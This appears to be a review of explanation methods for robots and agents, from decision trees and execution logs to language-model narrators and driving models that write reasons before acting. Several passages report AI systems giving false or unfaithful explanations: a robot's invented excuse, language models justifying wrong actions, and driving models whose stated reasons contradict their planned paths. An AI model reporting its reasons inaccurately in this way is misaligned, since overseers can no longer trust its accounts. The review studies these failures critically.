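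In Frogger, such a path might check for a car ahead and then for a free square to the right. If the agent had learned to ignore cars on its left, an accurate tree would not include them, even if a human player would naturally mention them. A change in the agent's policy can therefore change the explanation, whereas the Frogger generator lacks this connection. The 2023 paper calls the path a set of rules that the agent "may" have used, since the tree only approximates the policy. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) found that giving the language model this path greatly reduced hallucinations, or invented details, compared with other ways of describing the agent's observations.

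In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) use language models to choose an explanation tool that suits the user's question. The tools can identify the variables that most influenced an action, show the agent's expected outcome or work out what would have happened under a different policy. They tested the system on an agent controlling four connected water tanks. The system still relies on the language model to choose the right tool and describe its result correctly, but the evidence comes from the agent's policy.

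Developers now also use spoken thoughts to train the agents themselves. For *Game-TARS* (ByteDance Seed, 2025), players commented aloud at least three times a minute as they played, and the data helped train a model that writes out its reasoning at important moments before it acts. The developers preferred live comments because they considered it "nearly impossible" to reconstruct a player's thoughts accurately from a recording. They still edited the comments, using a language model to tidy the transcripts and a program to move each thought next to the later action it matched best.

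*RIG* (2025) instead records the actions of one trained policy, then uses GPT-4o to write a rationale for each action in a set of 200,000 examples. It uses these examples to train another model to reason before acting. The GPT-4o rationales are as detached from the original policy as those in Frogger. In the new model, however, the text comes before the action and can influence it, so researchers can test its effect by changing the text and watching what the agent does.

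## Answering an operator's questions during a mission

An operator supervising an underwater vehicle can't see it and usually has to follow it on a map. When the vehicle does something unexpected, the operator has to decide whether to wait or intervene. MIRIAM, the chat interface that Heriot-Watt University and the company SeeByte developed in 2017 and 2018, explains the vehicle's behaviour when the operator asks. Its explanations, like the Frogger generator's, come from people thinking aloud, but its developers used an expert instead of dozens of players and turned the expert's comments into a decision tree instead of training a neural network on them.

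### From an expert's comments to an answer

MIRIAM runs beside SeeTrack, SeeByte's map display. It uses handwritten rules to interpret typed questions, including follow-ups (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018, *Explainable Autonomy*). For example, an operator who has just asked about one vehicle's battery level can type "What about vehicle1?"

An operator's question about a battery can be answered from mission data, but that data doesn't include the reasons for the robot's behaviour. Those reasons come from a tree that the developers based on an expert's comments on recorded missions. The tree links a behaviour, such as spiralling up, to general reasons and then to more detailed ones.

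When the operator asks "why", the program checks the tree against the mission's current status and history. It finds the reasons that could apply and gives each one a confidence value, which it reports as high (above 80%), medium (40% to 80%) or low (below 40%). The developers chose these ranges with the expert, but neither of their 2018 papers explains how the program calculates the values. The wording comes from templates, because customers in the military and the energy industry prefer answers that don't vary.

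In one published dialogue, the operator asks why a vehicle is spiralling up. MIRIAM gives two possible reasons, each with medium confidence. The vehicle may be getting a GPS fix (a satellite reading of its position, which it can't get underwater) to improve the data from the survey it is about to start. Or it may be moving to its safe depth of five metres. MIRIAM then reports that the vehicle has reached the survey area. When the operator asks again, MIRIAM gives the GPS fix as the only reason, with high confidence.

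An operator can also ask why something hasn't happened. If a vehicle has gone a long time without a GPS fix, the answer to "why not?" gives the relevant constraints from the expert's model.

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues consider it an advantage that this method works with any control software, since the expert only has to watch what the vehicle does. But this also means that the answers won't reflect a change in the software until someone updates the tree. The confidence values don't solve this problem, because they apply only to reasons the expert gave. If a vehicle surfaces because of a fault the expert never mentioned, the program could rule out all but one of the listed reasons and give that one with high confidence.

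### Hedging and detail

Early users told the developers informally that phrases such as "it is likely" might lower their confidence in the system. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues did not report how many users said this, but they concluded that such phrases, though routine in weather forecasts, may not suit high-risk situations. Lower confidence may be appropriate, however, when the program can't decide between two reasons, because an operator who gets a definite answer is less likely to check it or ask again.

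The follow-up study varied the completeness and soundness of the answers. Completeness is how many of the possible reasons an answer includes, and soundness is how much detail it takes from the expert's tree. For example, "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix" has low soundness, and adding the place and purpose of the fix raises it. An answer can be sound in this sense and still be false, because soundness is measured against the expert's tree, not the vehicle's software. Every version of the answers used labels such as "(medium confidence)", so the study didn't test whether hedging does any harm.

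The 21 participants all worked with software for underwater vehicles, and on average they rated their existing knowledge above 6 out of 7. Each group of seven saw one style of answer in three mission videos. This table shows their average ratings, which are out of 7 except for trust.

| | All reasons, detailed | One reason, detailed | All reasons, brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand how the vehicles work | 5.05 | 4.81 | 5.57 |
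| Helped me understand what they were doing | 5.57 | 5.19 | 6.14 |
| Worth reading | 5.76 | 5.62 | 6.24 |
| Trust | 76.7% | 68.4% | 72.0% |

The brief answers that gave all the reasons scored significantly higher than both other styles on the two questions about understanding. The differences in trust and in whether the answers were worth reading were not significant. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues therefore recommend giving several possible reasons briefly.

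This is sensible advice for a busy operator, but the evidence for it is weak. The participants rated how much the answers had helped them, and nobody tested whether their mental models were correct. Each average combines 21 ratings, three from each of seven people. If the statistical test treated these ratings as independent, it made the result look more certain than it was.

Less experienced operators might need more detail than the participants, who probably already knew why a vehicle gets a GPS fix before a survey. In the earlier song recommendation study that defined soundness and completeness, the users had no special training, and explanations high in both worked best.

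Giving only one reason also made the program's answers seem inconsistent. In the second video, the most likely reason changed between the operator's two questions, and only people who had seen all the reasons were prepared for this. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that this may be why the one-reason group reported the least trust. The same group finished with the highest rating for understanding how the vehicles work. That could be due to practice, but everyone watched the videos in the same order, and only the last one included a "why not" question.

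### Fitting a model to the vehicle's behaviour

Companies such as SeeByte keep adding behaviours to their software, so someone would have to keep revising a tree built by an expert. In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023) trained a surrogate model on recorded behaviour. Developers can retrain this model when the software changes.

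The researchers first interviewed an expert to find out how SeeByte's software chooses between behaviours. They then selected five inputs, including the current objective, the type of progress, and whether the vehicle had found an obstacle. Ten simulated missions with robot boats produced 5,056 records, each containing these inputs and one of six behaviours, such as surveying, travelling or avoiding an obstacle. The researchers used these records to train a decision tree to predict the behaviour from the inputs.

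To find the cause of a behaviour, the program calculates Shapley values, which estimate how much each input contributed to the tree's prediction. It then puts the behaviour and its cause into a sentence. It can also answer "what if" questions about changed inputs, but these answers are based on the tree, and the boat might behave differently.

The tree predicted the right behaviour in about 90% of the simulated records and 99% of 1,331 records from a trial on the Charles River in Boston. The trial was probably easier, because the boats never had to hold their position, which the tree had sometimes confused with other behaviours in the simulations.

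These figures measure how often the tree predicts the right behaviour, which it can do without giving the right reason. During a survey, for instance, the progress type has a value that occurs with no other behaviour, so the tree can recognise a survey immediately. But this input seems only to describe what the boat is doing, so it wouldn't explain why the boat started the survey.

In one example, the boat had already begun a survey, but the progress type led the program to give a false explanation. The tree used three inputs for this prediction, but the Shapley values attributed it only to the current objective. The program can therefore misrepresent both the boat and the surrogate model.

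Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that the surrogate model's five inputs leave out some of the software's internal states. In the simulations, a boat sometimes found an obstacle and started to replan but still continued its task. The model missed this, probably because none of the inputs recorded it.

### Using the software's own decisions

A program can avoid this guesswork if the control software records its decisions. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *The "Why did you do that?" Button*, applied this idea to belief-desire-intention agents, the kind of program that Winikoff later used for contrastive explanations. Their software adds an entry to a log, or execution trace, whenever the agent forms an intention, selects a plan, gains a belief or performs an action. To explain an action, it works backwards through the trace:

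1. The agent performed the action because it had selected a plan that included it.
2. It selected the plan because an event had triggered it and the agent believed that the plan's conditions were true.
3. The event came from something the agent perceived, from its initial goals or beliefs, or from an earlier plan.

An agent may switch between several intentions, so the program numbers them to keep their histories separate. The first answer stops at the reason the agent selected the plan, and the user can click on part of it for more detail. For example, someone who asks why a robot lifted some rubble can then ask why it held a belief about the location (5, 5). If the belief is false, the answer can help a technician find the faulty observation.

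These answers report events that actually led to the action, but they may leave out part of the reason the agent chose it. If several plans suit a situation, the agent normally selects the one that comes first in its program. The explanation gives the conditions that made the plan suitable but not its position in the program. An operator would need to know that position to understand why the agent didn't use another suitable plan, but the prototype cannot answer "why not" questions.

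Koeman and colleagues also tried the button on software that chooses a drone's route between the legs of an oil rig, based on the wind and its tolerance for risk. The software's developers thought the explanations would be useful to inspection experts, but the experts did not test them.

*WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017) explains the movements of a robot that travels through a building without a map. At each step, the robot chooses how far to move or turn. Fixed rules can send it straight to a visible target or forbid moves that take it too close to a wall. If several options remain, small programs called Advisors score each one from 0 to 10, and the robot chooses the action with the highest total.

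| Advisor and its aim | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: get close to the target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| ElbowRoom: keep away from obstacles | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Convey: go through areas it often uses | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Explorer: go somewhere unfamiliar | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 |

Here the robot chooses Action 4, a long move forward. To decide which Advisors to mention, the explanation program calculates how strongly each one prefers this action to the others:

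*t* = (score for the action − the Advisor's average score) / standard deviation of the Advisor's scores

The results are 1.49 for Greedy, 0.71 for ElbowRoom, −0.34 for Convey and −0.78 for Explorer. The program excludes values between −0.75 and 0.75, so it mentions only Greedy and Explorer. The explanation it generates is that the robot moved forward because it wants to get close to the target, although it doesn't want to go somewhere it has already been.

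Both parts of this answer reflect actual scores, but ElbowRoom also affected the result. Without it, Actions 3 and 4 would have tied at 12 points each, and the robot would have chosen between them at random.

For a "why not" question, the program names the Advisors with the clearest preference between the two actions. It can also report the robot's confidence, based on how much the Advisors agree and how far the chosen action's total exceeds the average. In this example, the answer is "I'm not sure about my decision because my reasons conflict."

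Korpan and colleagues tested the program in a simulated office building with 230 destinations. Explanations took less than three milliseconds on average, fast enough to use while the robot is moving. The program rated the robot "not sure" about 55% of the decisions that its Advisors made and "really" sure about only 2%. If hedging does lower people's confidence, such frequent hedging would be a serious problem for this robot. But these levels depend on cut-off points that the researchers chose by inspection and had not tested on people. They also measure how strongly the Advisors support a move, not how likely it is to be right.

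| System | Source of the reasons | Connection to the decision process |
|---|---|---|
| MIRIAM (Chiyah Garcia and colleagues) | An expert's account, which the program checks against mission data | No direct connection; depends on how well the expert understands the vehicle |
| Surrogate model (Gavriilidis and colleagues) | A tree that imitates recorded behaviour | Approximate; can predict the right behaviour for the wrong reason |
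| Why-button (Koeman and colleagues) | A log of the agent's beliefs, goals and plans | Direct, but leaves out the order of the plans |
| WHY (Korpan and colleagues) | The Advisors' scores | Direct, but leaves out some of the scores |

The why-button and WHY are better for finding a fault, but they need control software that makes decisions through readable plans or scores. An expert's account or a surrogate model can also work with a neural network. MIRIAM may be good enough for an operator who is deciding whether to wait a few minutes, provided the vehicle is behaving in a way the expert has seen before.

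### What people want to ask

All four systems focus on "why" questions. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos and written descriptions of household robots doing jobs such as cooking and tidying, and asked what they would want to ask the robot. Only 9.8% of the 1,893 questions they produced were "why" questions. This table compares eight of the study's 12 question categories with what the systems offer.

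| What people asked about | Share of questions | What the systems offer |
|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% | MIRIAM reports mission status |
| What the robot can do | 12.6% | Nothing |
| How well the task went | 10.7% | WHY gives the robot's confidence in a single move |
| Why the robot did something | 9.8% | All four systems give reasons |
| Times and durations | 6.5% | MIRIAM estimates when a vehicle will finish |
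| How the robot knew something | 6.4% | The why-button traces a belief to its source |
| Possible problems | 6.1% | The surrogate model predicts the effect of a changed input |
| How the robot made a decision | 5.4% | WHY and the why-button report parts of the process |

The CoBots' log program can also answer many questions about times and past tasks. But to say what it could do, a robot needs other information, such as a list of its abilities or a model that predicts which tasks it could complete.

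Participants also rated, on a five-point scale, how important it was for a robot to be able to answer each of their questions. Questions about possible problems had the highest average (4.01), and "why" questions had the second-lowest (3.58). The surrogate model covers only a small part of what people want to know about possible problems, because it can't represent an event outside its five inputs or predict a behaviour outside its list of six.

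An operator may have different priorities from these participants. Only four participants had ever programmed a robot. Few of the scenarios involved failures, so there was often little reason to ask "why". The 24 people with more experience of robots asked a smaller share of their questions about details of what the robot did (15.7%, compared with 23.3% for the others). They asked more about possible problems and about how the robot makes decisions. This is a small group, but the result suggests that "what if" questions could be even more important to operators.

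### What the IEEE standard requires

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) covers both "why" and "what if" questions in its standard 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems. Its general principle is that people should always be able to find out why a system acted as it did (IEEE, 2022). The standard defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for five groups of people. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), who helped to draft the standard, give a simplified version of its requirements for robots in *IEEE P7001*.

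| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual | A recording of the robot's surroundings |
| 2 | An interactive manual | A log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
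| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user | Tools for visualising the log |

Winfield and colleagues left level 5 for users undefined. The description here comes from a slightly later draft quoted by Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) in *Mind The Gap*. They found no significant differences between this draft and the published standard in the parts they studied.

A robot can comply with the standard by reaching level 1 for just one group, so a robot with a good manual may not have to answer any questions. A higher level is also not always better for an operator. MIRIAM's developers chose to answer questions on demand instead of giving the continuous explanation that level 5 describes. Schor and colleagues surveyed and interviewed designers of algorithmic systems, and many did not find the standard's recommendations for users particularly appropriate.

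The standard defines transparency as truthful information relevant to the causes of a system's behaviour, which would exclude a false reason, even a plausible one. But Winfield and colleagues explain that an assessor checks only whether a required feature is present, and that the standard doesn't specify how the feature should work. A robot with a why-button could therefore pass even if some of its answers were wrong, unless the assessor also compared them with the robot's decisions.

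Level 4 for accident investigators is harder to satisfy with an explanation that is merely plausible. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, early driverless cars had event recorders that showed what went wrong but not why. To log the reasons for a decision, a recorder needs access to the robot's control software. Koeman and colleagues' execution trace contains such reasons, but MIRIAM's tree does not, because the vehicle never used the tree to make a decision.

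## Language models that explain robot records

An operator may not have time to read a robot's log during a mission, even if it contains everything they need. Many researchers now give a robot's logs, camera images or plan to a separate language model, which writes the explanation but doesn't control the robot. The model doesn't need sentence templates like the CoBots', and it can answer questions the developers didn't anticipate. However, it can also write fluent sentences that the record doesn't support.

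### From sensor data to narration

These systems usually pick out important moments, summarise the data from each one, find what is relevant to the user's question and generate text. RONAR, the 2024 system in *I Can Tell What I am Doing*, narrates the work of Stretch, a one-armed home robot. In experiments, Stretch did jobs such as putting a dirty cup in the sink and microwaving lunch. An average run produced about 1,000 snapshots of its camera, joint and plan data, too many to narrate.

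To choose the key events, a program measures how much the camera image changes and how far the robot's base, camera and arm move. It adds up the above-average values, marks a key event when the total passes a threshold, and then resets the total to zero. It also marks a key event whenever the robot begins a new step of its task.

RONAR then writes three summaries of each key event. For the environment, an object detector finds nearby objects, and the program lists their distances and positions. For the robot's internal state, a language model turns joint readings into words, so an arm at 19.23% of its full extension becomes "My arm is mostly retracted and not moving much." The third summary gives the task, its steps and the outcome of each step so far. This history can link a failure to an earlier one, for example when the robot has nothing to put in the sink because it failed to pick up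 the cup.

Finally, the language model writes the narration *n* for key event *t*:

*n*ₜ = LLM(*N*ₜ₋₁, *s*ₜ | *m*)

Here *s*ₜ is the new summary, *N*ₜ₋₁ is everything RONAR has narrated so far, and *m* is the mode. Alert mode mentions only what needs the user's attention. Info mode gives a few sentences without numbers or part names, and debug mode includes both. The earlier narrations are included so that the model can follow a rule against repeating them. The rule keeps the narration short, but an operator who looks away may miss something RONAR won't repeat. An early mistake also becomes part of the input for every later narration.

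The first step misses many failures. At the researchers' threshold, the program kept about 30 of the 1,000 snapshots, and only 62% of the robot's failures had a key event within 1.5 seconds. Using only the robot's changes of step would have given 12 snapshots and covered 57% of failures, so the camera and joint data added little at this setting. A much lower threshold kept 251 snapshots and covered 74%. The language model may still detect the result of a failure later, but it can easily get the time wrong.

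The summaries can be wrong too. One published example places two chairs "above the robot" and puts the sofa and a chair each to the left of the other.

Even so, the summaries help. The researchers used GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, and compared RONAR with the same model reading the raw data directly. RONAR explained failures 11% more accurately than GPT-4o did when it read the data as text, and 29% more accurately than when GPT-4o also had the images. RONAR also did 19% better than a version of itself that used only the camera. In a separate test, 24 people looked for failures in recordings and were faster with RONAR's narration than with the video alone. Adding graphs of all the sensor readings to the video did not make them more accurate.

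### Searching months of experience

RONAR narrates events as they happen, so it doesn't have to search for them. Answering a question about last week is harder because the record may be too long for a language model to read at once. *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues, 2024) organises the record as a tree. The lowest level holds the images, joint positions and speech from single moments. The levels above hold the objects in each scene and their spatial relations, then events, then goals. A language model groups the goals and summarises each group, then does the same with the summaries until a single summary covers the robot's whole history.

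When a user asks a question, the model starts with only the top summary. It writes short commands to open a branch, search inside it or close it. If no summary contains the answer, the model can send a stored image and a question about it to a vision-language model.

To test this system, H-EMV, the researchers joined up to 100 simulated household episodes into histories of nearly two months. They asked questions such as when the robot had done a certain task, and used a language model to mark the answers. They compared H-EMV with putting the whole history into one prompt. This table shows each method's share of fully correct answers and how many tokens it used. Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model processes.

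| Episodes in the history | Correct, one prompt | Tokens, one prompt | Correct, tree search | Tokens, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 120,000 | 51% | 3,100 |
| 25 | 35% | 422,000 | 46% | 15,000 |
| 50 | 24% | 1,055,000 | 32% | 4,900 |
| 100 | Too long for the model | – | 25% | 5,600 |

The tree is more efficient and more accurate, but a robot that answers one question in four correctly is little use to an operator. These figures also assume perfect perception, because the simulator supplied the correct objects and actions. A worked example in the prompt raised the score on the longest histories to 34%, but the score fell to 15% when the system had to recognise everything from images.

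Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues also ran a small test, with 30 questions about 3.3 hours of recordings from ARMAR-7, a newer robot in the same series as the kitchen robot ARMAR-III. With Gemini as the language model, the tree search gave three fewer fully correct answers than the single prompt (33% against 43%), but six more that were at least partly correct (73% against 53%). It used about a twentieth as many tokens.

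Of the 20 answers that were wrong or only partly correct, 19 involved a failure to find the right part of the tree. In one, the model needed to find the last time the robot grasped the milk but opened the wrong branch. Such an answer can describe a real event but be wrong because it is about a different occasion. Vague summaries also caused problems, since a label like "performed various actions" gives the model no reason to open that branch.

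### Learning what to forget

A tree that keeps everything will eventually fill the robot's storage. *Learning to Forget* (Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues, 2026) presents the successor, H²-EMV, which builds the tree while the robot works and deletes parts of it. Each item has an expiry time that depends on its level, for example 15 minutes for raw observations and a day for goals. When an item expires, a language model gives it a relevance score α, and the program extends its life by α times the default period. If the score is zero, the program deletes the item and leaves a placeholder that marks the time it covered.

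The model bases the score on written rules that it learns from users. If someone asks about a detail that the robot has forgotten, they can tell the robot that the detail was important. The model then adds or changes a rule, such as "Always record and retain the exact time when you visit the laundry area." People can read and correct these rules.

The researchers tested this with pairs of questions. They asked the first after the relevant details had expired, told the system to remember such things in future, and later asked the second about a similar event. The table gives the share of fully correct answers. The tree size counts goals and summaries.

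| Test | System | First question | Second question | Tree size | Tokens for answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 5 episodes | H²-EMV | 20% | 34% | 52 | 9,400 |
| | Same, without forgetting or feedback | 48% | 28% | 132 | 9,100 |
| | 2024 method | 58% | 44% | 95 | 14,600 |
| ARMAR-7 recordings | H²-EMV | 12% | 20% | 232 | 13,900 |
| | Same, without forgetting or feedback | 36% | 22% | 460 | 9,700 |
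| | 2024 method | 32% | 44% | 259 | 18,600 |

Only H²-EMV's accuracy improved in both tests, so feedback seems to help. But the paper's summary overstates the result by saying that H²-EMV maintains accuracy while cutting memory by 45% and computation at question time by 35%. Those savings match the comparison with the 2024 method in the simulation, where H²-EMV answered 27% of all the questions correctly and the 2024 method answered 51%. Deciding what to delete also used about 3.4 million tokens on the ARMAR-7 recordings, although the robot can do this at night.

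Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues then ran the system live on ARMAR-7 for several weeks. In one conversation, a user asked whether the robot had reached the fridge, and it answered that it had not. When the user asked why not, it replied that it had never tried. When the user then asked both questions together, the robot answered that it had stopped before arriving, but that the history did not document the reason. The last answer was the useful one, while the second was a false excuse, although the same system gave both with access to the same memory.

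### Rewording facts from an ontology

One way to prevent false excuses is to work out the facts before the language model writes anything. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues do this with an ontology, a formal store of concepts and the relations between them. Their ontology contains concepts such as a plan and its cost, and logical rules that can derive facts such as that one plan has a higher cost than another.

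The method was tested on a laboratory copy of an industrial job, in which a robot arm and a person inspect a tray of 12 metal cases for solid-state drives. The robot photographs each case and leaves it for the person if the robot's confidence is below a threshold. One person completed 18 runs with the robot. For each run, a program recorded the number of inspections, the total time and the number of times the robot was unsure. The program classed a value as typical if it lay in the narrowest range that covered at least 68% of the runs.

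An existing algorithm then retrieved the facts about each of the 153 possible pairs of runs and joined them into a text, with lines such as "'Plan X cost' has value '0'". The researchers instructed a language model to make this text shorter and easier to read without changing its meaning. They used three levels of detail and measured readability with the Flesch score, which is higher for text with shorter words and sentences.

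| Level of detail | Words before | Words after | Readability before | Readability after | Similarity of the two texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 19 | 87 | 86 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 742 | 105 | 68 | 81 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1,789 | 132 | 48 | 85 | 0.79 |

At the most detailed level, the original explanation would take about 12 minutes to read aloud, and the rewritten one would take less than a minute. That is a real gain, but the study didn't test the explanations on readers, and a readability formula can't measure whether people understand a text. For example, the rewritten explanations describe one run as "cheaper" than another, and few people would guess that this means the robot was unsure less often.

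The evidence that the rewording preserves meaning is weaker. The similarity score compares how often each word occurs in the two texts, ignoring common words. "Plan X is shorter than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is shorter than Plan X" contain the same words, so they would get a perfect score despite having opposite meanings. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues also read the explanations and found one of 941 words that mostly listed small differences. They did not report checking each statement against the ontology, which would be a better test and easy to automate, since the facts are already in a formal language.

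### Measuring invented content

In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) score an explanation as accurate only if it names the true cause and contains no false information about the task, so even one that names the right cause fails if it adds an invented detail.

HEXAR gives each part of a robot its own explanation program. On TIAGo, a home assistant robot, a language model reads the navigation logs, while a causal model explains how the robot asks people for help. A fixed template covers cases where a spoken sentence takes too long. When a user asks a question, a selector chooses one of these programs. In 180 combinations of situations and questions, HEXAR named the true cause significantly more often than a single language model that handled everything, included false information less often, and was faster.

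However, if any part of the last plan failed, the selector automatically chooses the program for that part, whatever the question was. Someone who asks why TIAGo recommended a particular pizza could be told that the robot's speech timed out.

Access to the robot's own data greatly improves a language model's explanations. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, a language model with data from the robot's modules explained between 78% and 100% of the test situations correctly. A vision-language model without this data did considerably worse in every test. Adding a dictionary of unusual terms, such as the product name of a kitchen cabinet, raised one score from 78.8% to 92.4%. Even with the robot's data, the language model could still invent objects. In an early trial, it treated a "greenish mug" as present because the robot's list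 of objects included a green apple.

Users can't be relied on to notice when a language model invents part of an explanation. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, 29 participants marked anything in the explanations that seemed false or illogical, but what they marked was not significantly related to what the model had invented. The models don't reliably detect an agent's mistakes either. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) used three older language models to explain an agent that adjusts electricity generation. When the agent took a wrong action, the models justified it 80% to 95% of the time.

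### Where errors enter

An operator who reads a false explanation can't tell which part of the system caused the error. The table illustrates the main types of error with CoBot-2's late delivery and gives the design most likely to catch each one.

| Error | Example | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong perception | A robot registers an open hallway as blocked | Looking at the stored image again (H-EMV), or comparing the camera with other data (RONAR) |
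| Missing entry | The log doesn't record who found the blockage | Placeholders for deleted periods (H²-EMV) |
| Wrong occasion | The answer describes yesterday's delivery | Giving times that the user can check, as the CoBots' log program does |
| Invented cause | "I stopped to recharge", when the robot didn't | Comparing each statement with facts derived beforehand (ontology) |
| True fact that played no part | People were in the lift, but this didn't affect the route | Changing the fact and running the decision again |

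Each of these checks has gaps. H-EMV can only look at an image again if the robot has kept it, and H²-EMV may delete it after 15 minutes. Placeholders mark what the robot has forgotten, but not what it never recorded. An ontology will also pass on a wrong perception as a fact. Better language models should make fewer search mistakes and invent less, but they can't recover reasons that aren't in the logs.

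### When the facts are true but the reason is wrong

The last error in the table is the hardest to detect, because every statement in the explanation agrees with the record. In the inspection experiment, the researchers varied the robot's confidence threshold and the order in which the person worked between runs, but neither is among the three properties that the ontology compares. The user can learn from the explanation that the robot was unsure less often in one run, but not that someone had lowered the threshold.

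*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* shows that a language model can misexplain an agent's behaviour even when it has an accurate record. The agents worked in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, and the researchers had programmed their behaviour, so the true reasons were known. In one test, the agents explored every room before clearing any rubble. The researchers picked 20 moments when an agent that cleared rubble first would have made the same move. Given examples of the agents' situations and actions, GPT-4 never identified the right strategy. Its explanations described the agents as clearing rubble as soon as possible, as most people would expect from the task description. When given the matching path from a surrogate model instead, it was right 18 times.

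A program has to test the decision itself to establish that a fact mattered. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes a program that does this for robots that run on behaviour trees, which choose a robot's next action according to whether its earlier actions succeeded or failed. The program replays the log up to the moment the user asks about. It then changes one fact at a time, works out the consequences and checks whether the robot would have made the decision the user expected. If no single change is enough, it tries changing two facts together, and so on up to a limit.

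CoBot-2 would take the same route if the lift were emptied but a different one if the hallway were cleared, so only the blocked hallway would count as a reason for the route. A language model can then put this result into words, but someone still has to check that the model adds nothing to it.

This test requires a readable decision program and a correct model of how facts about the robot's surroundings affect one another. If that model omits a cause, the search can't find that cause. A neural network that turns camera images directly into movements has no behaviour tree to rerun, so a log of its images and movements doesn't establish why it produced those movements.

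## Robots that write reasons before they act

Vision-language-action models are neural networks that take images and text and output movements. Some that steer cars or robot arms now write a reasoning trace before each movement. Because the trace comes first, it may influence the movement, as with the model trained on GPT-4o's rationales, and researchers have tested whether it does.

Many of these tests use Alpamayo, a family of driving models from the chip maker NVIDIA. NVIDIA (2026) released Alpamayo 1.5 in March 2026. It takes camera images and the car's recent motion and writes a sentence about what to do and why. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives the example "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red." A second network, the action expert, then outputs 64 waypoints, the car's planned positions over the next 6.4 seconds.

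NVIDIA says these sentences explain the car's decisions, help with safety audits and build trust. In an article for developers, it also wrote that they "mirror human thought processes". *Alpamayo-R1*, the 2025 paper on an earlier model, reports up to 12% better planning accuracy in difficult cases. It also describes using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to "enforce reasoning-action consistency". The released version of Alpamayo-R1 that outside researchers tested lacks this last stage of training, but Alpamayo 1.5 has it. By August 2026, NVIDIA's *LLM Info* page listed a newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super, which may behave differently from both.

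### Three routes from the cameras to the movement

A model that writes a reason and then moves could be using its images and text in any of these ways:

```
Through the text:   images → text → movement

Around the text:    images → text
                    images → movement

Both:               images → text → movement
                    images → movement
```

Alpamayo's action expert receives information from both the images and the text. If a movement depends only on the text, a wrong sentence will produce a wrong movement. But the movement may instead depend only on the images, in which case deleting the text would change nothing, even if the text is true and matches the movement. How much the action expert uses each input depends on what it learned in training, which nobody can determine from the design.

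Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the model's performance. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, learning to write about pedestrians might teach a network to notice them, even if the part that plans the path never uses the sentence. According to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), some driving models learn from written reasoning but shorten or drop it on the road because writing it takes too long. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) similarly concludes that longer or more explicit text doesn't by itself improve a robot arm's policy, and that reasoning helps when it is reliable, relevant to the action and shapes what the network learns.

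The 12% improvement in planning is evidence that Alpamayo-R1's reasoning helps it plan, but it doesn't establish that a particular sentence is the reason for a particular manoeuvre.

### Driving just as well without reasons

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models with and without written reasoning to test what the reasoning contributes. They built a set of about 50,000 examples from recordings of human drivers. To produce the reasoning, they gave the language model GPT-4.1 the scene and the path the driver took, and asked it to explain the path. The driving models learned from reasons that GPT-4.1 had made up for someone else's driving, much like the rationales for Frogger.

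The researchers then withheld different kinds of information. Motion data means the car's current state, recent path and navigation goal, given to the models as text. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the human driver's, and the closed-loop score comes from letting the plan steer a simulated car. Both scores are for three-second plans, and higher is better.

| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
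|---|---|---|
| Images, motion data and written reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images and motion data | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Motion data only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and written reasoning | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Leaving out either the reasoning or the cameras made almost no difference to the driving, but leaving out the motion data made it much worse. Song and colleagues propose that these models plan mainly by extending the car's recent motion, and that their written reasoning is a by-product. They call this the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis.

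Two further tests support this. When the researchers replaced the decision in a model's text with an incompatible one from another scene, its closed-loop score fell only to 92.17. They also mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent path, so that a drift to the left became one to the right. In every case they inspected, the model still wrote correct reasons for turning one way but planned a path going the other way. Reinforcement learning did not restore the link between the written reasons and the planned path.

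Song and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a network gives to different parts of its input. In the final layer, 27% of the planned path's attention went to the motion data, 19% to the written reasoning and less than 2% to the images. This evidence is harder to interpret, because 19% is a sizeable share and attention doesn't show how the network used the text.

The experiment shows that a model can learn not to use the reasons it writes. But the test is poorly suited to measuring the benefits of reasoning, because a model can pass it without cameras: most cars carry on with what they were doing over three seconds. Written reasons might matter more when something unexpected happens, or in models built specifically for driving.

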